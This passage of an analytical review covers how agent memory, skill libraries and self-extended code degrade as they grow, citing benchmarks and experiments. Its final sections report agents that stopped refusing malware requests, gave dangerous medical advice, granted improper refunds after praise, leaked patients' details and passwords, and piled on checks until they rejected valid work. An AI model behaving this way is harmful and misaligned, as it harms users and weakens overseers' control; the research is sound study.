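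tianpan.co recommends falling retrieval precision as the leading indicator of a bloated memory. It was a poor guide to success in Reddy's experiment. Discarding the oldest records left the agent with 3.8% precision and 94 solved tasks. On 50 new tasks, the unlimited store had the highest precision of all (45.2%) and solved 47, one or two fewer than the limited ones.

The experiment was unlikely to detect a modest harm because the agent's score was close to perfect, the stores held at most a few hundred records, and the polluted condition was run only once. The pollution also favored TraceRetain, which gives records a lower score for failure, because all the fake records were failures.

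A much smaller share of the natural records was bad for Reddy's agent than for the hospital agent. Reddy's agent succeeded 86% of the time without any memory. The hospital agent, when it saved everything, got 13% of questions right, so most of what it saved was wrong. This difference explains the contrast between the two agents in Reddy's clean runs, but not in the polluted run, where three quarters of the store was junk. The explanation there may be that each of Reddy's records includes the outcome, so the model can see that an attempt failed and avoid repeating it. If so, recording whether a task succeeded may protect an agent better than limiting the number of records.

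### Four ways a memory ages

Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to measure how well an agent remembers facts about its user, which is a different problem from reusing worked examples. A program generates 50 sessions of conversation, about 122,000 tokens in all, and plants facts in them, some of which change later. The conversations cover six settings, including research, software planning and everyday life. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the agent answers questions about what it should know. The program checks the answers by rule against an answer key, without a language model as judge.

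The benchmark separates four kinds of decline. Compression means that the memory system drops details when it writes or summarises. Its loss is the share of planted facts missing from the store at session 50. Interference means that similar records crowd out the right one. Its loss is the fall in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50, counting only facts still in the store. Revision loss is the share of changed facts for which the agent gives a version other than the current one. Maintenance loss comes from something operators do to the agent. To measure it, the researchers replaced the model that writes the memory, at session 30, and compared how many stored facts survived in that run and in an otherwise identical run that kept the same model.

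They tested ten memory systems. These are the losses for five of them with gpt-6-luna, a recent OpenAI model, in percentage points.

| Memory system | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history with a search (Naive RAG) | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| MemoryOS | 0 | 22 | 85 | 0 |
| SimpleMem | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |
| Notes the agent manages itself | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
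| Summary that the model keeps consolidating | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |

The systems that keep everything lose no facts, but they have trouble finding the right one and often return an old version. The consolidated summary usually has the latest value of facts that change, but it has lost nearly all the facts that stay the same.

Interference would show up most directly in a count of records, because it gets worse as similar records build up. Revision problems also raise the count when a system keeps old versions, but ten versions of one address add as much to the total as ten different addresses. In longer runs of 200 sessions, search over the raw history got worse once a fact had more versions than a search returns, so the number of versions per fact would be more useful than the total number of records. Compression problems would not show up in the count at all, because the consolidated summary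 stays short and would look like the tidiest of the five memories.

A count might also miss facts lost during maintenance, or make the loss look like tidying. The largest such loss occurred in another consolidated summary, after the researchers replaced the model that wrote it, Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently with the newer Haiku 5.5. An operator would normally regard that change as an upgrade, but by session 50 the share of early facts still in memory was 64 percentage points lower than without the replacement. Haiku 5.5 loses more facts than Haiku 4.5 when it writes such a summary from the start, so the existing summary became more like one Haiku 5.5 would have written.

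To find where errors arise, Zhu and colleagues repeat the questions with parts of the memory system replaced by perfect versions. Suppose the agent scores 50% unaided, 80% when given every relevant item in its own store, and 95% when given the relevant passages of the original conversation. Failures in search account for 30 points of error, because the facts were in the store but didn't reach the model. Failures in writing to the store account for another 15, because the conversation contained information that the store lacked. The remaining five points come from the model answering incorrectly even when it had the evidence.

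Newer models help when they control what goes into the store, but they don't make memory growth harmless. With both gpt-6-luna and the much older GPT-4o-mini, search over the raw history lost 37 points to interference, because neither model can use a passage that the search doesn't retrieve. When the model managed its own notes, revision loss fell from 50 points with GPT-4o-mini to six with gpt-6-luna.

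The researchers chose how many lookalikes and revisions to plant, so the losses don't estimate what happens in real deployments. Their direct questions may also overstate how well the agents perform. When the agents needed the same facts for a task, such as drafting an email to "my gym", accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. Most failed replies still looked complete, and the agents asked the user for the missing detail in only a minority of failures.

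### Notes that are no longer true

In AgingBench, the conversation contains the new value somewhere, but in ordinary life people often don't say that an old fact is no longer true. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who says they cycle to work and months later mentions having broken a leg. The two remarks don't contradict each other, but an assistant planning next week's commute should infer from them that the user probably can't cycle.

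The benchmark has 400 such cases, buried in up to 150,000 tokens of other conversation, with three questions each. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, for instance as a request for a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third is a request for a commute plan. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. The models often had the newer evidence available but didn't act on it.

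Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a user who used to live in Portland finds a scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. A careful assistant might ask instead. Part of the 45% may therefore reflect a strict answer key, and newer models may well do better, but the bicycle cases are hard to excuse.

*When Does Memory Help?* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, also found that agents often fail to act on good evidence. In 55 episodes, the agent retrieved the correct, latest value among its records, but it acted on that value in only 30. Because the sample is small, the true share of ignored values could be anywhere from about 32% to 59%. Better retrieval barely changed this share. The study also planted outdated records, and only one of the memory systems it compared, a hybrid, showed harm that survived correction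 for multiple comparisons. A system that used a language model to extract facts stored corrupted records that rigid text patterns had rejected, so a more capable extraction method can also be less selective about what it stores.

*The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested what makes an agent follow an old note, using four small Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. When the old note was the only information available, the models followed it 92 to 100% of the time. In another test, the prompt also contained the current value from an authoritative source. For example, a calendar puts a meeting in Room B, and an old note puts it in Room A. The three larger models ignored a plain old note almost every time, while the smallest followed it in 19% of cases.

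The order reversed when the researchers made the old note look recent. In the most misleading version, the 8-billion model followed the note every time and the smallest model followed it 63% of the time. A newer date added 56 percentage points to the share of all answers that followed the note for the largest model and 26 for the smallest, averaged over other changes to the note, such as its source and position. A date one day newer was enough, and longer gaps added little. The larger models read the dates correctly and relied on them, which is normally the right approach.

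A false date may be worse than no date. An agent can easily create one by copying an old fact into a new summary, and a clean-up job that rewrites the whole store could give every record a false date at once. The remedy would be to record when a fact was last confirmed separately from when the agent wrote the note. Hu and Ramachandran found that adding this kind of information to notes helped all four models, the larger ones most. Settling the conflict before the model saw the prompt brought all four close to a perfect score. These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial agents, so the pattern needs checking on larger models.

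### Size, quality or staleness

No experiment has varied size, quality and staleness together, but two tests by Xiong and colleagues kept the number of records fixed, and performance still changed. In the first, they added noise to the driving agent's starting records and allowed no additions, and its performance dropped quickly within 500 tasks. In the second, they capped the hospital agent's memory at its original 100 records but let good new results replace less useful ones, and the agent did far better than when the original 100 were left unchanged.

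For agents that reuse their past work as examples, the quality of the records is therefore the best predictor of decline, but a capable model may cope with many bad records, as Reddy's did, particularly if they are labelled as failures. For agents that keep facts about people and projects, staleness is probably the better predictor. In AgingBench, the raw-history system with gpt-6-luna gave an old version for 54% of the facts that had changed, though every record had been accurate when the agent saved it. Filtering records as they are saved can't catch that kind of error, and pruning by track record catches it only after the agent has used the outdated record several times.

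Memory size matters least, but it still matters. The same raw-history system lost 37 points on facts that were correct and had never changed, because the store had been deliberately filled with similar ones. An assistant that manages forty similar client accounts would accumulate similar facts in normal use, while one that keeps a single person's diary might store ten times as many records and seldom confuse two of them.

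## Experiments in which agents write their own skills and code

Skills written by language models are much less useful than skills written by people. On SkillsBench, human-written skills raised an agent's pass rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while model-written skills didn't raise it. An agent that saves a skill after every task may therefore be accumulating skills that don't improve its performance.

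Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Library Drift*, blame the failures of self-written skills more on poor upkeep than on poor writing. They define library drift as the state in which a library of such skills makes an agent's expected pass rate lower than it would be with no skills. They expect the library's growth to cause drift. Weak skills pile up because nothing checks their results, near-copies crowd good skills out of searches, and stale skills mislead the agent without producing an error message.

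### A hundred rounds of writing and retiring skills

Zhang and colleagues tested their remedy on short Python problems with Claude Opus 4.7. They dropped every problem the model had solved five times out of five, sampled 100 of the rest, and used 60 for learning and 40 for testing. For each problem, the system picks one skill or none, and the model writes its program in a single attempt. When a program for a learning problem fails, another call to the model labels the cause. Once three failures share a cause, the system writes a skill about it. It adds at most two skills per round.

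A clean-up step then gives each skill a contribution score,

$$\hat c = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{failures}}{\text{uses}},$$

and retires any skill that has at least 100 uses and a score of −0.10 or lower. The library holds at most 50 active skills, so a new one may push out the lowest scorer. A fixed guide tells the model how to write skills.

The pass rate on the test problems started at 25.8% and averaged 58.4% over the last ten of 100 rounds. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the system wrote about 152 skills and retired 89. The researchers also changed one setting at a time and ran each version three times. In the table, the gain is the average pass rate over the last ten rounds minus the average over the first ten, in percentage points.

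| Version | Active skills at the end | Test problems given a skill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50 | 73% | +32.8 |
| Skills written but never shown to the model | 42 | 0% | +0.2 |
| Closest search result always shown | 42 | 98% | +7.7 |
| No writing guide | 50 | 80% | +18.7 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | 50 | 80% | +37.4 |
| Cap of 100 skills | 100 | 75% | +31.7 |
| Early retirement | 2 | 19% | −1.9 |

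None of these versions lets the library grow without a cap or a retirement rule, so the experiment doesn't test the growth that is supposed to cause library drift. *Ratchet* cites the +0.2 result as what happens with "no librarian", but that version had both the cap and the retirement rule. It had no way for the skills to reach the model, so the result shows only that skills don't help if the model never sees them.

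Doubling the cap, the closest test of growth, left the average gain almost unchanged, although gains in individual runs ranged from 17 to 44 points. Three runs are too few to show whether larger libraries make the outcome less predictable.

*Ratchet* also reports a trial with a full coding agent, Claude Code, on harder software tasks. The pass rate rose from 65% to a peak of 87% within 20 rounds. A peak score overstates the improvement because it comes from the luckiest round. In the Python experiment, even the version that never showed skills to the model peaked about nine points above its starting score.

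### When retirement does the damage

In the early-retirement version, the system retired any skill whose score was zero or lower after only 20 uses. It retired 51 skills and kept two. The final loss of 1.9 points is less than one test problem in 40, though scores fell in all three runs. The agent also missed a gain of about 33 points, which was the larger loss.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to bad luck in small samples, which must be part of the explanation. For a skill with a true pass rate of 50%, the contribution score has a standard error of 0.22 after 20 uses and 0.10 after 100.

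The formula itself probably did more harm. It measures how often the agent passes with a skill, but not whether it would have passed without it. A score of zero means a pass rate of 50%, and the model started at about 26%. Suppose a skill raises the pass rate on its problems from 26% to 45%. In 100 uses it has 45 passes and 55 failures, so it scores −0.10 and even the patient rule retires it. A skill that lowers the pass rate on easy problems from 80% to 70% scores +0.40 and stays. Under the strict rule, most useful skills would have looked like failures in the early rounds, which could explain why the library collapsed to two skills, even without much bad luck. *Ratchet* concedes that its retirement rule "measures correlation, not causation".

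This weakens the paper's mathematical guarantee, which depends on the score correctly estimating a skill's effect. The guarantee is also loose, because it allows the expected pass rate to fall as much as 35 points below the no-skill level. That level was 26% here, so even a pass rate of zero would satisfy the guarantee.

Running each task with and without a skill helps separate the skill's effect from the task's difficulty. *SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) does this and uses a language model to judge which result is better. The judge also tries to determine whether the skill gave poor advice or the agent ignored good advice, because rewriting a correct rule would make things worse. The system built a library of 22 skills for Microsoft's Excel agent, which raised the agent's pass rate on 50 new spreadsheet tasks from 16% to 52%.

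Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, use a score that takes less compute, a running average of results on the tasks for which the system retrieved the skill. This score has the same weakness as the contribution score, but the weakness matters less when the system compares skills for the same category of task. The system also adopts a revised library only if it does better on a separate set of tasks. Retired skills go to a "graveyard", and no new skill may reuse a retired name, though a rewritten copy under another name could presumably still get in.

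The early-retirement runs did give some warning. The library had shrunk to two skills by round 30, while the pass rate declined only gradually. An overseer watching only for growth would have missed this. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an operator could stop and investigate when the share of tasks given a skill drops below 50%, but they haven't tested that threshold.

### Large libraries that agents seldom reuse

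*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how different models write and use skills. Agents were given 100 tasks in each of five fields (law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics), ordered so that earlier lessons could help with later tasks. After each task, the agent received feedback and could create or revise skills. GPT-4o, by far the weaker model, built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used its skills less often. It tended to save a narrow skill for each task, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex merged related lessons.

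GPT-4o, the weaker of the two models, built a library that grew with little reuse, but the scores suggest that this didn't cause most of its weakness. When every task started from scratch, with no skills or history, GPT-4o averaged 0.21 out of 1 across the five fields and GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.56, so most of the gap existed before either model had a library. When the models kept their skills and history, their averages rose to 0.28 and 0.64. GPT-4o gained about 0.07 with its cluttered library, nearly as much as GPT-5.3-Codex and slightly more than Claude Opus 4.7, which gained 0.06.

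Skills also added little for the two stronger models. In three of the fields, Guan and colleagues let these models keep their history and feedback but not write skills. They averaged 0.585 this way, compared with 0.582 with skills and 0.469 from scratch. Skills tended to help with tasks that had one exact answer and hinder open-ended ones. The researchers didn't run this comparison for GPT-4o, so its skill library may have hurt its performance in ways that the averages hide.

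A common cause would explain the pattern well. A model that doesn't notice when two tasks are of the same kind will fail more often and also write two skills where one would do. Pruning its library wouldn't fix that. Low reuse could still help an overseer spot an agent that isn't learning general lessons from its work.

High reuse isn't reassuring by itself, either. *SkillFlow* (2026), another benchmark of agents that write skills, found that the best libraries usually contain one or a few skills that the agent keeps revising, but also that once a wrong skill enters the library, the agent often repeats its mistake in later tasks. A wrong skill that the agent keeps using would score well on any measure of reuse. In the Python experiment, the version with the highest usage, 98%, gained less than a quarter as much as the full system, which let the model decline every skill it was offered.

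Researchers can also measure precision, the share of the skills an agent uses that are right for the task. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), the precision of the coding agent Codex fell from 42.3% to 5.9% as the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, but its success rate rose from 35.4% to 42.0%. An agent can evidently open many irrelevant skills and still find what it needs.

The same paper found that an agent can write better skills when it knows which past attempts failed. When Gemini wrote skills from a mixture of successful and failed attempts, labelling the failures raised its score on one benchmark from 0.40 to 0.75. The labels made little difference when it had only successful attempts to learn from. A library built from unlabelled failures could therefore be bad even while it is small.

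The share of skills in use can also fall for two different reasons. Suppose an agent uses 70 of its 100 skills, and the library then grows to 400. If the agent still uses 70, the share has dropped from 70% to 17.5%, but the extra skills may simply be going unused. If it now uses 35, the new skills may have displaced useful ones. An overseer therefore needs to know the number of skills in use as well as the share.

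### A stress test that raised size and defects together

*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) treats a skill library as software that needs maintenance. It marks each skill on how often it succeeds, whether it duplicates another skill, whether its output fits the skills that depend on it, how often it fails, and whether it has a check on its output. The library's health score is the plain average of these marks over all its skills, so ten dangerous skills among 2,000 would barely change it. The maintenance routine merges duplicates, repairs or retires faulty skills, and adds missing checks and converters.

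In a stress test by Song and colleagues, the library grew from 200 skills to 2,000 while the share of defective skills rose from 15% to 90%. They had only 229 real skills, so they filled the larger libraries with deliberately damaged copies. Because size and the share of defects rose together, the test can't show which caused the harm.

More surprisingly, there wasn't much harm, even though the library was ten times larger and mostly broken. On simulated household tasks, the agent that chose skills with a plain search dropped from 43.4% to 35.9%, while the other four agents without SkillOps lost at most 2.1 points. These agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and scored badly throughout, so the weakest of them had little room to drop further.

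The SkillOps agent stayed near 80% and finished 31 points ahead of its best rival. It received the correct inputs for its skills and its rivals didn't, which probably explains most of that lead. In a separate test with 200 skills, in which every agent received the correct inputs, SkillOps led by 8.9 points.

The benefit of maintenance alone was smaller. Cleaning a 200-skill library improved seven other agents' scores by 0 to 2.9 points. Switching off maintenance in SkillOps's own agent lowered its score by 7.6 points with both 200 and 1,000 skills, so the loss didn't grow with the size of the library.

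### What a cap can push out

When an agent's skill library has a size limit, the agent can lose skills it might need later. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had agents learn algebra, then geometry, then number theory, with one limited library for all their skills. When the library was full, the system deleted the skill that the agent had used least often. The agent had no geometry problems to solve during the number theory stage, so the system deleted some of its geometry skills, though they would have been useful again if geometry problems had returned.

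Yu and colleagues then protected skills with a good record and made room by merging related ones. With two small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o mini, final scores rose in all three subjects, but only by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Geometry, the main example of lost skills, gained just 0.4 and 0.3 points with the two models, while number theory gained 2.4 and 2.6, even though the agent had only just learned it and had no time to forget it. Better merging may therefore have helped more than protection from deletion. The experiment shows that a cap can cause useful skills to be deleted, but the loss was small here, perhaps because the models could already do most of this mathematics without them.

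The same researchers found a stronger effect in agents that rewrite their own workflow, the sequence of steps they follow for each task. The agents started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks and adapted it to difficult ones. They kept adding checks, each of which made sense after some failure, until the workflow rejected valid actions and abandoned tasks it could have finished. When the researchers reminded the optimising model (GPT-5.1) of what had made the original workflow succeed, the workflow stayed shorter and completed 52.8% of simple tasks instead of 41.8%, and 33.4% of difficult ones instead of 23.9%. The longer workflow therefore did worse on both kinds of task, but its length may be only a symptom, because the reminder also changed what the workflow did.

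### How an agent's code changes as it keeps extending it

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied programs instead of skills. They wrote 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to add support for other languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. At each checkpoint, the agent sees only the new requirements and its earlier code. It never sees the tests, and nobody tells it how to organise the program.

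Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already very complex. Each function $f$ has a mass that depends on its cyclomatic complexity $CC(f)$ and its number of lines:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\times\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}, \qquad \text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with } CC>10}{\text{mass of all functions}} .$$

For example, a program might have three functions with complexities of 3, 6 and 9 and lengths of 16, 25 and 36 lines. Their masses are 12, 30 and 54, and erosion is zero because no function has a complexity above 10. The agent then adds a feature to the largest function, which grows to a complexity of 12 and 49 lines. Its mass becomes 84, and erosion rises to 84/126, or 67%. If the agent had put the feature in a new function with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, erosion would have stayed at zero. The measure can reveal a bad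 habit of adding code to functions that are already large, but in a small program a single edit can change it sharply.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. If a 200-line program has 50 duplicated lines and 30 that match a pattern, with 10 lines in both groups, its verbosity is (50 + 30 − 10)/200, or 35%. Adding 50 clean lines would lower it to 28%, so a program can grow and become less verbose. Verbose lines aren't the same as the introns of evolved programs, since a duplicated line may well do necessary work.

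Across 15 models, erosion rose during 77% of runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints as it added another pair of near-identical branches for each new option. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

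| | Agents' code | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Erosion rose over time in | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

The difference in level is large, and only 18 of the human projects were as verbose as the average agent program. Some of it may come from the rules, many of which the researchers based on wasteful code they had seen agents write. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because a step for an agent is a whole new feature, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled versions. Most of the human projects were also well past their first few features, which may matter because entropy per file in Java projects climbed early and then usually levelled off. A fairer test would have people build the same 36 programs.

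Erosion also doesn't distinguish human hobby projects from popular human-written frameworks. It averaged 33% in hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) and 37% in frameworks with more than 10,000. One might have expected a larger difference, although popularity isn't the same as quality.

The more important uncertainty is whether eroded code makes agents fail. Agents' programs passed the tests of their main features at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start and 35.5% at the end, while the cost per checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its starting level. But later checkpoints also require more, which could explain both changes. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give an agent a clean version of the program at a late checkpoint and see whether it did better.

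The published results suggest caution about treating erosion as a warning sign. GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion of the 15 models and passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, the highest share. Across all 15 models, the correlation between erosion and this pass rate is about −0.5, but it is close to zero when GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are excluded.

The researchers also told three models to avoid verbose and over-engineered code. GPT-5.5's erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex also wrote cleaner code, but GPT-5.4 passed slightly fewer checkpoints and GPT-5.3-Codex passed the same number. Cleaner code didn't help any of the models within eight checkpoints. It might help over eighty checkpoints, or when a person has to read the code, but the benchmark didn't test either case.

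### Size, growth, reuse and contribution as signals

Total size was the worst signal. The Python experiment produced libraries of 42 to 50 skills with gains from 0 to 37 points, and a library of 100 did as well as one of 50. Counting skills also misses growth within a skill, which still counts as one component however long it gets. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words as an agent patched it after each failure, including repairs for particular cells of particular spreadsheets.

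Growth rate is informative if it counts additions and removals separately. After the full Python system reached its cap of 50 active skills, it kept writing new ones and retiring others, so a net count would have shown no change. But a high rate of writing isn't a bad sign in itself. A version that rewrote its own writing guide every ten rounds produced 24% more skills than the full system and improved slightly more. The rate would be easier to interpret alongside a count of new kinds of task, since an agent that gets no new kinds of work has little reason to write new skills.

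Reuse is almost as easy to log as size, and it distinguished GPT-4o from GPT-5.3-Codex. It needs to be compared with a baseline from the same agent, because good results came with usage of 70 to 80% in one experiment but would come with far less in an agent that does rare, specialised jobs. A fall in reuse is worth investigating, but it may result from clutter, over-pruning or a change in the agent's work. Reuse may rise because the agent has found a good general skill or because it keeps repeating a mistake.

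Contribution comes closest to what an overseer wants to know, provided it is measured by comparing runs with and without the skill, but it also takes by far the most runs to measure. Testing 50 skills on 100 tasks each, both with and without the skill, takes 10,000 runs. At a pass rate near 50%, the margin of error for each skill's contribution is still about 14 percentage points, or somewhat less if both sets of runs use the same tasks. Overseers can reduce the number of runs by using reuse to find the few skills the agent relies on most and testing only those. These are also the skills that could do the most damage if they are wrong.

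## Safety tests: does accumulation make agents behave worse?

An agent can get better at its job and more dangerous at the same time. Most of the experiments so far counted completed tasks, and an agent sometimes completes a task because it skipped a check. Safety tests measure other behavior, such as whether the agent refuses to write malware or keeps one patient's records out of a reply to another patient.

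In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term misevolution for cases where an agent's own learning makes it worse. They tested agents that retrained their own model, stored memories, made tools or redesigned their workflow, and found some loss of safety in all four types of agent. The memory and tool experiments matter most here because the model itself did not change in them.

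### A coding agent that stopped refusing

One of the agents, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on a benchmark of ordinary software problems for three rounds and condensed what it had learned into written strategies. Shao and colleagues then tested it on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious programs. Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests and fulfilled 0.6%. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4% and fulfilled 20.6%. In the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor produced anything that counted as a success.

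This comparison has only two data points, so it doesn't show whether twice as many strategies would do more damage. It also doesn't show what in the strategies caused the damage. Advice on completing coding tasks may make a request for malware look like one more coding task. That guess fits the finding that a simple change to the prompt helped. When instructed to treat the same memories as references and make its own decision, the agent fulfilled 13.1% of the requests and refused 66.9%.

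### One refund can be enough

A second experiment gave the agent a memory of past actions and the feedback each had received, in 40 cases across sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote these records by hand so that some shortcut had always received good feedback, then gave the agent a new request for which the shortcut was wrong. One medical agent, whose records showed good feedback for reassurance, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. On average across seven models, 71.8% of answers were unsafe with the memory, and none were unsafe without it. This shows that a biased memory can mislead a capable model, but not that ordinary work would produce such a memory.

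Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. The logs show that the agent had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with high ratings. The researchers conclude that a particular experience can trigger misevolution through memory, whereas safety declined gradually in models that retrained themselves. The memory store was hardly larger at round 60 than at round 50, so its size would have given no warning.

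The evidence for the sudden change is weak, since it seems to come from one run and ten questions. But the mechanism is plausible, and if it is right, an overseer should count all the records an agent has ever written, rather than only those it still keeps. Suppose each new record has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of teaching the agent a harmful habit. The chance that the agent has learned one is then about 10% after 100 records and 63% after 1,000. An agent that keeps only its latest 50 records may have written as many as one that has kept 5,000, and so had as many chances to learn a harmful habit.

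### The same questions, a longer memory

A rising number of incidents in a real deployment doesn't show that memory is the cause. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at the energy company Enron, dating from before its collapse. The number of unsafe replies rose, but it also rose for an agent with no memory, because the emails were getting more sensitive.

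The researchers therefore asked the same 40 questions each time, with an agent's memory built from the first 200 interactions in a stream, then the first 400, and so on. They did not save the answers. They counted a reply as a violation only if it was unsafe, the same model replied safely without memory, and the unsafe content came from a stored record. None of the stored material came from an attacker. In a typical failure, a medical office assistant answers one diabetic patient's question with details from another's file.

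Violations became more common as the memory grew with most of the eight memory designs. On two artificial streams of about 4,000 interactions each, designs that search the whole history reached violation rates of roughly 30 to 50%. A design that favours recent records stayed between 10 and 20%, however long the history was. Designs that summarise tended to do worse than those that return the original text, because a summary can merge facts that were harmless separately. For example, one agent had stored emails offering two employees severance of £15,000 and £25,000, and it promised a third employee £20,000.

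This is the most direct evidence that growth itself can make an agent less safe, but the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use because the researchers chose many of the questions after at least one design had failed on them in a pilot. The rate also has to start at zero, since an empty memory can't cause a violation by this definition, so the important finding is that it kept rising. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend, at lower rates, with randomly chosen questions. Shuffling the interactions lowered some of the curves but didn't remove the trend, so it came mostly from what the memory contained rather than the order in which it arrived.

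A gradual rise can come from sudden changes like the one at round 60. If the answer to each of 40 questions turns from safe to unsafe when one particular record arrives, and those records arrive at different times, the average rises gradually.

Another test came closer to isolating the effect of the amount of memory. The researchers gave agents on OpenClaw and a similar platform a note describing a workflow that would expose passwords, then surrounded it with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations. In all seven combinations of model and platform, agents exposed passwords more often as this padding grew. GPT-5.4 levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw and reached 30% on the other platform. No agent pointed out the problem. The padding was unrelated to the task, but much of it concerned configurations and services, which may have made handling passwords seem routine. Repeating the test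 with padding about holidays or cooking would show whether volume alone has this effect.

The researchers also built a monitor that checks the retrieved records before the agent replies. It caught 97 to 98% of the violations on the two artificial streams. Judging from its published scores, roughly half of its warnings were false, which is tolerable if a warning only makes the agent answer without its memory.

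### Misleading records in a store of fixed size

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how bad records already in an agent's memory store affect its behaviour. The benchmark has 108 advice questions in seven fields, including healthcare and finance, and 83 tool-use tasks. Each comes with a mixture of correct and misleading records. A misleading record, such as a note that coffee relieved a headache, is usually accurate but omits a warning. The agent answers three related questions in turn, and each answer goes into the store.

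Nine models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave harmful or misleading responses to about 76% of the first questions in both halves of the benchmark. To measure memory's effect, the researchers removed it for some of the models. On the advice questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round failure rate was 67% with memory and 27% without. On the tool tasks, removing memory made almost no difference to the two models tested. Qwen3-32B, for example, failed 77% of the time with memory and 78% without. Memory therefore explains many of the failures on advice questions but hardly any on tool tasks, which were difficult to do safely even without it.

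The same comparison casts some doubt on the benchmark's claim that agents get worse from round to round. Models without memory also failed more often on the later tool tasks, so those tasks were probably harder. The evidence is clearer for feedback from simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution. By the third round, this feedback had raised the average failure rate on the same advice questions from 75% to 86%.

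The researchers first tried adding safety guidelines to the prompt, which lowered first-round failures on advice questions from 76% to 56%. Then they gave the agents web search and a tool for correcting misleading records, and failures fell to 38%. The web search may explain much of this improvement, because on tool tasks, where the agents had the correction tool but no search, failures fell only from 76% to 69%.

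Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, repeated the 40-case memory test on 11 newer models. Averaging the published results over the models gives these shares of unsafe answers:

| Field | No memory | With memory | With memory and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
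| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

Unlike the average model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memory, so a biased memory does not inevitably make a model's answers unsafe. In customer service, GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0% without memory to 100% with it. The reminder eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales but did not reduce them in customer service.

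Liu and colleagues also found a case in which self-modification did no harm. OpenClaw agents spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and could rewrite the file that holds their core instructions. The researchers then tested one agent's rewritten file with four models against 30 attacks hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often with all four models, although for two of them the difference was a single attack. This is probably because the agents had been reading posts about safety, which made up 34 of the 100 most popular posts.

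### How an agent can lose its safety rules

Accumulation might also do harm by pushing safety rules out of an agent's memory. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that this will happen gradually if memories are selected for task success. Which records are kept or returned often depends on how relevant they are to typical requests or how well the tasks went. A rule against running a user's code outside a sandbox matches few requests and never helps the agent finish sooner, so it scores badly, and once it is deleted the agent has no record that it existed.

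Scores based on results could be even harsher on safety rules. A rule that stops an improper refund leaves the agent with an annoyed customer and a bad rating, so the rule looks like the cause of a failure. *Let Them Sleep* (2026) reports a similar mistake in a memory system that prunes itself. In one conversation, the system pruned 43% of its store and finished 19.5 points below the baseline. It had assumed that any memory involved in a failure had caused it, which is wrong when the task is just hard. The test measured accuracy, but such a system could make the same mistake with a safety rule.

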